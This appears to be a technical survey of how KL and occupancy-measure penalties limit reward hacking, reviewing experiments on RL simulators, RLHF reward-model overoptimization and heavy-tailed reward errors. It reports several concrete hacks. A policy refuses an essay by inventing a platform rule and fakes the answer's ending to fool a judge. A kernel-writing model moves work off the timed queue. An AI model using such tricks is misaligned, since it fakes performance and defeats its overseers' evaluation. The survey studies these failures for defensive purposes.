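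With the ordinary penalty, setting the coefficient too high does much less harm than setting it too low. In traffic, a coefficient 40 times the best one still gave −2.11 thousand, slightly better than the reference policy. In the pandemic simulator, the strongest setting gave −12.33, slightly worse than the reference policy. A cautious designer would therefore choose a strong penalty, and would get an agent that behaves much like the reference policy and performs little better.

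The occupancy penalties are more sensitive to the choice of coefficient. With χ² on occupancy, the insulin agent beat the reference policy at coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025, but fell to −93.3 thousand at 0.0025 and to −113.3 thousand at 0.05, the strongest setting. A penalty of that strength based on the exact divergence would have kept the agent near its starting point. But the discriminator only estimates the divergence, and a large coefficient magnifies its errors, which may be why the agent got worse.

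In both the traffic and insulin simulators, the best χ² penalty on occupancy had a coefficient equal to one fifth of the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy, which a designer can measure. The same rule gives −12.18 in the pandemic simulator, slightly above the reference. A single setting, fixed in advance, would therefore have avoided harm in all three simulators and brought a large gain in two of them. However, this pattern was found after the fact in a few environments, and the theorem doesn't explain it, since the formula for λ would give one fifth only if the proxy and true rewards had a correlation of about 0.98.

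### Later tests of the occupancy penalty

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reran ORPO in the same simulators and raised the same complaint, that choosing the setting by true reward is infeasible in practice. They also found that the original implementation updated the discriminator too few times. As a result, it underestimated how unusual some of the agent's behaviour was, and ORPO agents still visited situations that the reference policy never reached. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced those visits. In the pandemic and insulin simulators, the discriminator detected no such visits by any agent, and Liu and colleagues are unsure whether there were none or the discriminator missed them.

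Their alternative replaces the single proxy with a set of suspects. Suppose all the designer knows is that the true reward has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. Many rewards fit that description, and the method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The worst case has an exact formula. If g is the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

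r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

This bound is somewhat tighter than the earlier one. In the example with r = 0.6, g = 1 and χ² = 1.21, it guarantees a gain of 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 under Theorem 5.1. It still depends on the χ² divergence between occupancy measures, so in practice the method is a refined version of the same penalty.

Liu and colleagues selected r by worst-case return, which requires no access to the true reward, and arrived at 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for insulin. Their policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO, which is unsurprising because they were trained for that. More usefully, the policies were competitive with ORPO on the true reward, which suggests that a designer can set the penalty without access to the true reward and without losing much performance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a worst case is hard to interpret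 when the real r is unknown. They also left the ordinary KL penalty on actions out of their comparison, so their results support penalizing occupancy but do not retest how badly the action penalty performs.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) asked whether any suitable coefficient exists in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their own proposed guard screens the agent's training data, and they tested the occupancy penalty as the closest alternative. In each of four gridworlds, they prepared a safe reference policy, a policy that hacks the reward, and an ideal policy trained on the true reward. They then computed the penalised objective for all three and looked for a coefficient that would rank the ideal policy first.

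Such a coefficient must be small enough that the ideal policy's extra proxy reward outweighs the penalty for its divergence from the reference, but large enough that the hack's extra reward does not outweigh the hack's penalty. When the hack is farther from the reference than the ideal policy is, both conditions can hold only if moving from the ideal policy to the hack gains less proxy reward per unit of divergence than moving from the reference to the ideal policy. This is not guaranteed. One of the gridworlds rewards the agent for pushing diamonds and penalises it for pushing rocks, but a switch changes the recorded reward for rocks to +10. No coefficient worked in that gridworld for any of the ten seeds, with either KL or χ².

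The researchers tested two divergences, KL and χ², and two ways of deriving a policy from the agent's value estimates in each of the four gridworlds, for a total of sixteen combinations. In nine of these, no seed had a workable coefficient. Every seed had one in only one gridworld, where the agent can take a forbidden short cut when its supervisor is away, and only with one of the two ways of deriving the policy. χ² did better than KL in some cases and slightly worse in one.

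Opryshko and colleagues calculated this for three finished policies and did not train an agent with the penalty. Training might have found a fourth policy that improves on the reference without hacking. In their tomato-watering gridworld, at most 30 percent of seeds had a workable coefficient, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues succeeded in a similar gridworld. The reference policies probably account for much of the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then added a 10 percent chance of a random action, so the best policy was close to the reference and the sprinkler hack was far from it. Opryshko and colleagues used a policy that had learned in a version of the world without the exploit but had not yet mastered the full task. From there, the ideal policy was often no easier to reach than the hack.

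## Language models trained against a learned scorer

The KL penalty became standard in training chatbots, where the proxy is a reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues trace its spread from Stiennon and colleagues' summariser to OpenAI's InstructGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and DeepMind's Sparrow. Researchers also made the first careful measurements of the penalty's effect on language models.

The results matter for agents with environment rewards because a chatbot that writes a single answer is an easy case for the KL penalty. The chatbot has no later situations to drift into, so the weakness seen in the insulin simulator cannot arise. The reference policy can already do the task, and the reward model has usually learned from similar text. However, a learned scorer is probably wrong in more places than a test suite, so an optimiser has more errors to exploit.

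### A large model in place of the truth

Researchers need the true reward at many points during training to see when a policy starts to exploit its reward model, but human labels on that scale are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, instead used a synthetic setup that later researchers copied. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model's score, which the policies never trained on, served as the true reward. The policies were GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, that had already been trained on human demonstrations.

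The researchers optimised against each proxy using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. The reinforcement learning used PPO, with no KL penalty except in one experiment. Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The model writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. This selection produces a KL divergence from the original policy of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers.

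One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Out of a hundred, the proxy's top answer was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Results for single questions are noisy, and at 30,000 samples the top answer was one about potholes that both models scored fairly highly. Averaged over many questions, though, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell as optimisation continued.

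### The shape of the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score is

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. (The researchers call them α and β, but b is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β.) The gain is in standard deviations of the gold score.

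With illustrative values of a = 0.45 and b = 0.15 for reinforcement learning, the gain is 0.45 when the policy is 1 nat from where it started and 0.88 at 10 nats. It peaks at 1.11 at about 55 nats, then falls to 1.05 at 100 nats and 0.74 at 200. At about 400 nats, the policy is no better than before training.

For any values of a and b, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, and the curve is quite flat near the peak. Stopping at half the peak KL loses about 5 percent of the best possible gain, and stopping at twice the peak KL loses about 8 percent. But the position of the peak, exp(2(a/b − 1)) nats, is very sensitive to the quality of the reward model. If a/b is 2.5 rather than 3, the peak comes at 20 nats instead of 55, and if a/b is 3.5 it comes at 148. A KL target that works well with one reward model may therefore be badly wrong for another.

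Best-of-n loses all its gain at four times the KL of its peak, but this rarely matters because reaching that point takes so many samples. If the peak is at 4 nats, or roughly 150 samples, the gain would disappear at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero KL, so it probably fails when the KL is very small.

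The two constants roughly correspond to two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for favorable noise, and if the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in proxy reward is real. The true reward still rises, however. It falls only if the proxy becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from the proxy's training data, and the researchers think this is mostly what b measures. Larger reward models had a smaller b and about the same a, so their curves peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

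Making the policy larger did not make the problem worse. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Larger networks did hack more in the traffic experiments of Pan and colleagues, but those policies had to learn their task from the flawed reward, whereas both language models could already write competently before this training. Two sizes are also too few to establish a trend.

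### The penalty as early stopping

In the one experiment that used a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, with several penalty coefficients. At any given KL divergence, the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised one, but gold scores followed the same curve against KL divergence with or without the penalty. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL divergence. The researchers therefore compared the penalty to early stopping, since training without the penalty and halting at the same KL divergence would have given the same gold score.

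The theory predicts the higher proxy reward. The optimal penalised policy has the highest proxy reward that any policy can reach at its KL divergence. Unpenalised training also makes changes unrelated to the reward, which increase the divergence without raising the proxy reward. Surprisingly, the additional proxy reward brought no measurable gain in true reward. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and true reward, the researchers left it out of their other experiments.

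They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They are also puzzled that PPO's limit on step size seems to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, and the results suggest another reason for caution about KL. For the same amount of optimisation, reinforcement learning moved the policy many more nats than best-of-n did. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead of KL, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. The paper notes that a policy can drift a long way without affecting either reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. A limit of 10 nats therefore restricts how far a policy can move, but it doesn't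 determine how much of that movement exploits the reward.

If the penalty only determines where on the curve training ends, raising the curve requires a better proxy. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers collected fresh labels and trained a new reward model k times during a run. If the constants stay the same and the distances add across rounds, the true reward at distance d increases by b·d·ln k. With the illustrative values above, four rounds would add about 1.5 to a peak gain of 1.1. They derived this result from the formula and did not test it.

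The same rise and fall appears in methods that have the penalty built in. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a loss derived from the KL-penalised objective and needs no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and its relatives, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

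### A retest with modern judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with newer systems in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that scored answers from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 models from Alibaba as judges, then trained policies against those judges for up to 1,200 steps. Every judge that scored answers without reasoning first led to severe reward hacking. Most of the policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while the gold judge's scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak, much as larger reward models had in the earlier experiment.

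The largest of these judges, trained from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, agreed closely with the gold judge on ordinary answers, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used this judge to test the KL penalty, training Llama-3.1-8B against it with no penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies hacked the reward in a similar way at every setting, which the researchers considered consistent with the 2022 result.

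It is less clear how much each weight restrained the policy. Liu and colleagues write that the policies could earn high training rewards when the weight was "larger than 0.01". They may have meant "smaller", since a smaller weight leaves the policy freer to pursue the reward. If the heavier weights did hold down the training reward, they didn't protect the gold score. Otherwise, the test provides little evidence about strong penalties.

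Even the heaviest KL weight, 0.1, may have restrained the policy only weakly. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the scores of eight answers to the same prompt and divides the differences by the group's standard deviation. If one standard deviation is the unit of reward, the formula for the optimal policy at this weight multiplies the odds of an answer that scores one unit higher by exp(10), or about 22,000. This is only a rough guide, because the scaling changes during training. As the eight scores converge, dividing by their smaller standard deviation magnifies small differences, so a fixed weight restrains the policy less.

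### When the gold judge is fooled too

The same researchers found that a gold score can be misleading. Some of their judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their own before giving a score. The gold scores of policies trained against these judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, instead of showing the usual collapse.

Liu and colleagues read the Llama policy's answers and found that it had stopped doing the task. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, it refused, claiming that platform rules forbade writing text. It then wrote a line that made the answer appear to have ended, added a note praising the refusal, and invented a rule that banned exactly this request. The gold judge called the refusal correct and gave it a 9, although its instructions were to mark down text crafted to win a high score. The policy used this strategy in all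 100 answers the researchers inspected. It also beat a Gemini model about 90 percent of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues wrote that their models were not powerful enough to actively manipulate the proxy, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models were. By 2026, a policy with 8 billion parameters could fool a judge with about 120 billion, and a researcher who looked only at the gold score would have recorded a success. The KL tests used only a judge that did not reason, so they don't show whether a penalty would have prevented this strategy. A KL penalty is at least meant to discourage such answers, since an ordinary Llama model would almost never write them.

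### Experiments in which a penalty helped

Laidlaw and colleagues obtained a more favourable result when they extended their comparison of penalties to a language model. Their reference policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy was a reward model with only 70 million, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the true reward. The reference policy's true score was 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. (A χ² penalty did slightly better, at 16.94.)

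The penalty therefore prevented a loss of about 7 points, and the policy gained less than half a point over its starting score. The full set of results also shows how narrow the useful range was:

| KL coefficient | Median true score |
|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 8.80 |
| 0.00025 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.33 |
| 0.8 | 16.25 |

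Only two of the nine KL coefficients gave a median score above the reference policy's 16.37. The three smallest did no better than no penalty, within noise, and the two largest left the policy about where it started. Even at the best coefficient, one of the five training runs went badly wrong. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained policies' answers with the reference policy's, the median run won 51.5 percent of the time, but the worst won only 12 percent.

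*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) compares training methods on summarisation and on a helpful-assistant task, with a Gemini model as the evaluator. DPO and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, also needed strong KL regularisation there to avoid reward hacking and reach their best scores. This is good evidence that the penalty is useful in practice, but the paper tuned each method for its best evaluation score rather than comparing penalised and unpenalised policies at the same distance.

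*ODIN* (2024), from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, examines a common and easily measured form of reward hacking, in which policies write longer answers that are no better. Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, so reward models learn that preference and policies learn to pad. The researchers trained many policies under different settings and plotted each one's win score against the average length of its answers. The win score measures how often a language-model judge preferred the policy to the starting model. A good guard against this kind of reward hacking should raise the win score at a given length.

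A larger KL weight prevented excessive length, but the policy also stayed closer to its starting point and its win score fell. That fall may overstate the loss in quality, since language-model judges also tend to favour long answers. When the researchers capped the reward for each answer, the KL weight had little effect. Tightening PPO's clipping range improved the win score at a given length by about 2.5 points, although the best range was harder to find once the reward was capped.

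*ODIN* changes the reward model instead. The researchers gave the network two outputs and trained their sum to predict human preferences. They trained one output to correlate with length and the other not to, then used only the second as the reward. The resulting policies had better win scores at the same length than those trained with the ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary one had a larger tuning budget. As with larger reward models in the OpenAI experiments, a better proxy improved the trade-off itself.

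### Does a cautious start make later training safer?

Developers often train a model on a fixed dataset and then continue with reinforcement learning on its own answers. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping a model closer to its reference in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second, though one might expect it to make the model safer. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO at three values of β (0.310, 1.000 and 2.379), where a higher value ties the policy more closely to the reference. They then trained each version further against the average score of three small reward models, and used accuracy on school mathematics problems as the true reward. Their measure of cumulative hacking damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

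The paper's explanation is that cautious training narrows the variety of a model's answers, which leaves later training with fewer legitimate ways to improve and steers it towards errors in the reward models. The measurements barely support this, because the variety of answers, measured as entropy, was almost identical in the three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82. The theory is also shaky, because the argument in the main text requires entropy to fall as β rises, but the derivation in the appendix shows it rising.

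The damage measure also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues divide the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtract the second from the first, and add up the difference only while the proxy is ahead, but it was behind for most of the training. In the least cautious version, the difference fell as low as −3 million, which suggests that one of the starting values was close to zero. There are no error bars, and three values would fall in the predicted order one time in six by chance. They also used β to set the strength of the KL penalty in the second stage, so the most cautious start came with the strongest later penalty, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. At most, the experiment is a reason to test whether caution in one stage carries over to the next.

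### Equal distance or the end of the run

Much of the disagreement about the penalty comes from the point at which researchers compared policies. Gao and colleagues compared them at the same KL divergence, while Laidlaw and colleagues compared them at the end of training. On the illustrative curve from earlier, an unpenalised run that continues to 400 nats finishes with almost no gain, while a penalised run that settles at 100 nats finishes with a gain of 1.05. The penalty appears to add a full standard deviation if only the final scores are compared, but the unpenalised policy had the same gain when it passed 100 nats. Laidlaw and colleagues did not report an early-stopped run, so their 16.81 could reflect either a real improvement or just the effect of stopping at the right time.

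The quality of the proxy also matters. In the OpenAI experiments, the decline began earlier and was steeper with smaller reward models. A proxy with 70 million parameters should therefore cause a large decline in a run without early stopping, so a penalty has more to prevent.

The strength of the penalty probably explains part of the 2026 result. If Laidlaw and colleagues had tried only their three smallest coefficients, they would have concluded that a KL penalty does nothing. The two groups scaled their rewards differently, so the weights that Liu and colleagues tested may have been equivalent to those small coefficients, despite being numerically larger. Weak penalties cannot explain the 2022 finding, since those penalties were strong enough to make the policies settle at shorter distances but did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

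With a KL penalty, a policy can settle at a safe distance from the initial policy without anyone monitoring it, while early stopping uses less computing power and needs no coefficient. Both require the developer to guess where the true reward peaks. To find out whether the penalty has any other advantage, researchers would have to plot true reward against KL for penalised and unpenalised runs, as in the 2022 experiment, with coefficients ranging from too small to have any effect to large enough to prevent learning.

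## A proof about rare, extreme errors in the reward

The experiments with learned scorers tested only a few coefficients on a few reward models, so they could not show whether some penalty would guarantee a good outcome. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for some rewards, no KL penalty can guarantee one. If errors in the reward are rare but extreme enough, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying very close to the reference policy and doing the task no better than the reference policy does. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

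The proof splits the proxy reward U into two parts:

U = V + X

V is the true reward and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy.

### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the chance of exceeding some high value t. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential:

e^(at) · P(X > t) → ∞ for every a > 0

Otherwise the tail is light. The normal distribution has a light tail, and a value more than 10 standard deviations above its mean turns up about once in 10²³ draws. If the probability of exceeding t is 1/t², the tail is heavy, and a value above 10 turns up once in 100 draws.

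*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), an earlier post from the same project, explains why the difference matters. When the sum of two independent light-tailed quantities is very high, usually both are fairly high, because an extreme value of either one is disproportionately unlikely. With heavy tails, one of the two usually supplies nearly all of the total. If the error has the heavier tail, an extremely high proxy score therefore almost always comes from an extremely large error.

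### A fixed gain for a vanishing drift

Theorem 1 shows that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution Q, any target mean M and any small ε > 0, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and KL(P‖Q) < ε. The proof constructs P by making rewards above a threshold t more likely, scaling down the rest in proportion, and then letting t grow.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², and a new policy raises it to 1/t. Each of those errors is worth more than t, so together they add at least about (1/t) × t = 1 to the mean reward. (With exactly this tail, errors above t average 2t, and the gain is closer to 2.) Most of the KL divergence comes from the answers that became more common:

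(1/t) · ln[(1/t) / (1/t²)] = (ln t)/t

| Threshold t | Chance under the reference policy | Chance under the new policy | (ln t)/t, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 0.000014 |

The remaining answers become slightly rarer, which lowers the exact divergence at t = 1,000 from 0.0069 to 0.0059. The gain stays the same down the table while the divergence shrinks towards zero. At the last threshold, even a β of 1,000 would subtract only 0.014 units of reward from a gain of at least 1. Larger gains also require little divergence. For example, raising the chance to 100/t at a threshold of a million adds at least 100 to the mean, with a divergence of about 0.002 nats.

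The same construction fails with a light tail. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), raising it to 1/t would produce a KL divergence close to 1 nat however large t was, and with β above 1 the penalty would exceed the gain in reward. With a normal tail, the divergence would grow with t.

The formula for the optimal policy also fails once the reward is heavy-tailed, because its normalising total Z is then infinite at every β and the penalised objective has no maximum. A model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards cannot have a truly heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to those values.

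Theorem 3 extends the result from distributions to policies. The proof raises the probability of every high-scoring answer by the same factor, which adds no divergence beyond that of the rewards, and then constructs a policy that writes answers with those probabilities. The theorem assumes that actions have predictable results and that the reward depends only on the final state. These assumptions hold for a language model writing one answer, but they may not hold for an agent in a random environment. A trading policy, for example, can't make a lucky market jump more likely.

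Theorem 2 shows why the true reward doesn't improve even when the proxy reward grows without limit. If a quantity has a light tail, a limit on KL also limits how far its mean can rise, and the possible rise shrinks to zero as the KL does. If the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 0.0059 nats can change its mean by at most 0.11, and the KL in the table's last row can change it by at most 0.005.

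Such a policy is also hard to detect from its answers. At t = 1,000, someone who read 100 of them would have a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing unusual. In this example the penalty mostly changes the form of reward hacking, since it still allows an exploit that is very rare and earns a very high reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that penalising the KL divergence of occupancy measures instead of actions has the same weakness.

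### When a weaker penalty is better

Theorem 4 is the paper's positive result. If V and X are independent and both have light tails, and V has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β falls towards zero.

The formula for the optimal policy makes this plausible, because its factor exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). When the true reward V and the error X are independent, exp(X/β) has no effect on the distribution of V, so the policy improves the true reward as though the error were absent. Some of the drift only raises the error. For example, if V and X are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, a β of 0.5 raises the true reward by 2 and the proxy by 4, with a KL divergence of 4 nats. A β of 0.1 raises them by 10 and 20, with a divergence of 100 nats.

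This conclusion would be reassuring if its assumptions held. Light tails remain a standard assumption in later theory. For example, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-regularised learning with an imperfect model, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

### Tests on open reward models

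Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but random tokens are a poor substitute for text from a reference policy.

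Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring text directly, using a method developed to find jailbreaks. The best string they found scored only about 2.2, and the Llama model would almost never write it. A policy that wrote it 1 percent of the time would drift from that model by 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

These results suggest that neither model allows the reward gains at low KL divergence shown in the table. They are not conclusive because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and a better search might find higher scores. The error could also be heavy-tailed even if the reward is light-tailed, because a heavy-tailed true reward could cancel it out, although the researchers consider this unlikely.

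### Errors that depend on quality

Theorems 1 to 3 hold however the error relates to the true reward. Theorem 4 assumes they are independent, and Kwa and colleagues warn that in practice they probably aren't. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under optimisation, which should not happen if errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues favour dependence as the explanation, though OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

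A reviewer of the 2023 post gave an example of how dependence arises. Smiling faces are normally a good sign that people are happy, but not in a world full of artificial faces. Errors of this kind occur mostly where the proxy no longer tracks the goal, so they don't behave like random noise.

Even an error that averages zero at every level of true reward can do damage. In a counterexample from the paper, true reward is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of average get a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers are scored exactly. About 0.5 percent of answers then score above 5 because of error, while only about one in 3.5 million has a true reward above 5. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore selects mediocre answers. The paper says their true reward approaches 0 in the limit.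 Direct calculation gives 1, but true reward still doesn't keep rising with the score. The proxy's correlation with true reward is about 0.52 here, so the positive result can fail even when the two are fairly well correlated under the reference policy.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had separately proved that whether optimising a measure backfires depends on the tail of the error. They distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) then dropped the assumption that the true reward and the error are independent. When the two are jointly normal and the true reward varies more than the error, the true reward keeps rising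 with further optimisation, whatever their correlation.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example is much worse, because the largest errors occur on the poorest answers. With a tail of 1/t², the true reward averages 1 over all answers but about one millionth among those whose proxy reward exceeds 1,000. They model optimisation as keeping only answers above a threshold, not as training with a KL penalty. A policy that drifted as in the table would write answers with a proxy reward above 1,000 once in a thousand times and lose only about 0.1 percent of its true reward.

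### Would training find these policies?

The theorems prove that bad policies exist but don't show that training reaches them. Kwa and colleagues describe these policies as one family of high-scoring policies among others. They think that maximising reward minus a fixed multiple of the KL divergence is more likely to make both reward and divergence grow, which could let the true reward grow too.

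They are more worried about controllers that hold KL at a target, such as the one Ziegler and colleagues used. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. Quality and frequency both use up the KL allowance. Once exploits are extreme, lowering quality reduces the proxy reward only slightly, so the policy does better by giving up quality and making its exploits more extreme.

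A commenter on the forum version of the proof, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), objected that a policy can learn such behaviour only if training samples some of the extreme answers, whose rewards would then be trivial to spot as outliers. Kwa agreed and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in a sentence about detecting these policies. He was still concerned about future training methods that might generalise to situations the agent never visited, or that people could not inspect.

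The worked example partly supports the commenter. In two million episodes, about as many as Ziegler and colleagues ran, the reference policy would produce an error above 1,000 roughly twice, and would almost certainly never produce one above a million. So the drifts with the smallest KL are the least likely to turn up in training. But an error of 1,000 is already large enough to make the penalty negligible.

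Common training methods also limit the effect of extreme rewards. GRPO, for example, rescales the scores within each group, so an answer that scores higher than seven equal ones gets an advantage of about 2.6 whether the gap is one point or a million.

Ordinary training can miss even the rare rewards that developers want. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models to make code run faster. Models trained with GRPO and a similar method ended up copying the original program. The paper's own method gives more weight to reward levels that the policy seldom reaches, and the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times faster. This method would presumably give the same extra weight to a rare measurement error, so better exploration could remove some of the protection that poor exploration now provides.

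### Bounded rewards

The effect cannot occur when the reward has fixed upper and lower limits. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a drift of d nats can change the mean by at most √(d/2). At 0.007 nats that is less than 0.06, compared with at least 1 in the heavy-tailed example, and this maximum change shrinks to zero as the drift does. Pass-or-fail tests give bounded rewards, but profits are unbounded, and game scores and speed-ups may be too. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* gives two more possible sources of extreme rewards: bugs in physics simulators, which can produce values thousands of times larger than normal, and judges that an agent could trick into writing down an enormous number.

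Bounding the reward prevents only this form of reward hacking. In the earlier two-behaviour example, an exploit worth just one extra unit of reward still became dominant when β was low, although adopting it required a KL divergence of several nats.

The limit must also apply to each answer's reward, not to the average. If training caps the average, a policy can reach the cap through a few extreme errors. The KL penalty then pushes the policy's KL towards zero, which leaves the true reward at its starting level.

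Capping the reward sometimes distorts the task. Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to account for very large gains or losses. Its owner, however, would worry about large losses.

Speed-ups are a current example of an open-ended reward. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a language model trained to write faster code for Nvidia graphics processors, with a KL term in its objective. The timer measured only the main queue of work, so the model learned to move work to other queues. In the initial version, 82 of 250 programs used this trick, and the apparent average speed-up was 18-fold. The developers fixed the timer and clipped the normalised reward at 1.5. The final programs had a median speed-up of 1.42, a mean of 3.12 and a maximum of 120, so a few very large values still dominated the mean. Using an exploit in a third of all programs is a larger change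 than the tiny drift in Theorem 1, but the KL term evidently didn't prevent it.

*AMDKernelVault* (2026), a more recent recipe for AMD processors, includes the cap from the start. The speed part of the reward grows with the square of the logarithm of the speed-up, up to a maximum of 1.5, which a program reaches by running four times faster. A timing error that made a program look a thousand times faster would earn no more than 1.5 for speed.

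There is also evidence from chatbots that capping the reward can partly replace the KL penalty. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, and lowering the cap on the reward had a similar effect.

### Penalties that respond to extreme ratios

The forum post suggests changing the penalty instead of the reward, by limiting how much more likely any action may become. If no answer could become more than 10 times as likely as under the reference policy, errors above 1,000 would occur at most once in 100,000 answers and add only about 0.02 to the mean.

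Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied a smoother version, the Rényi divergence:

D_α(π‖π_ref) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_π[(π/π_ref)^(α−1)]

As the order α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to answers whose probability has risen by a large factor. Order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), a rescaling of the χ² divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used. In the worked example, the order-2 divergence stays near 0.69 nats however large t becomes, so the gain is no longer possible with almost no divergence. With a heavier tail of 1/t^1.5, order 2 would not be enough, and the order would have to be at least 3.

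Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward if the tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy tails, but not power laws such as 1/t².

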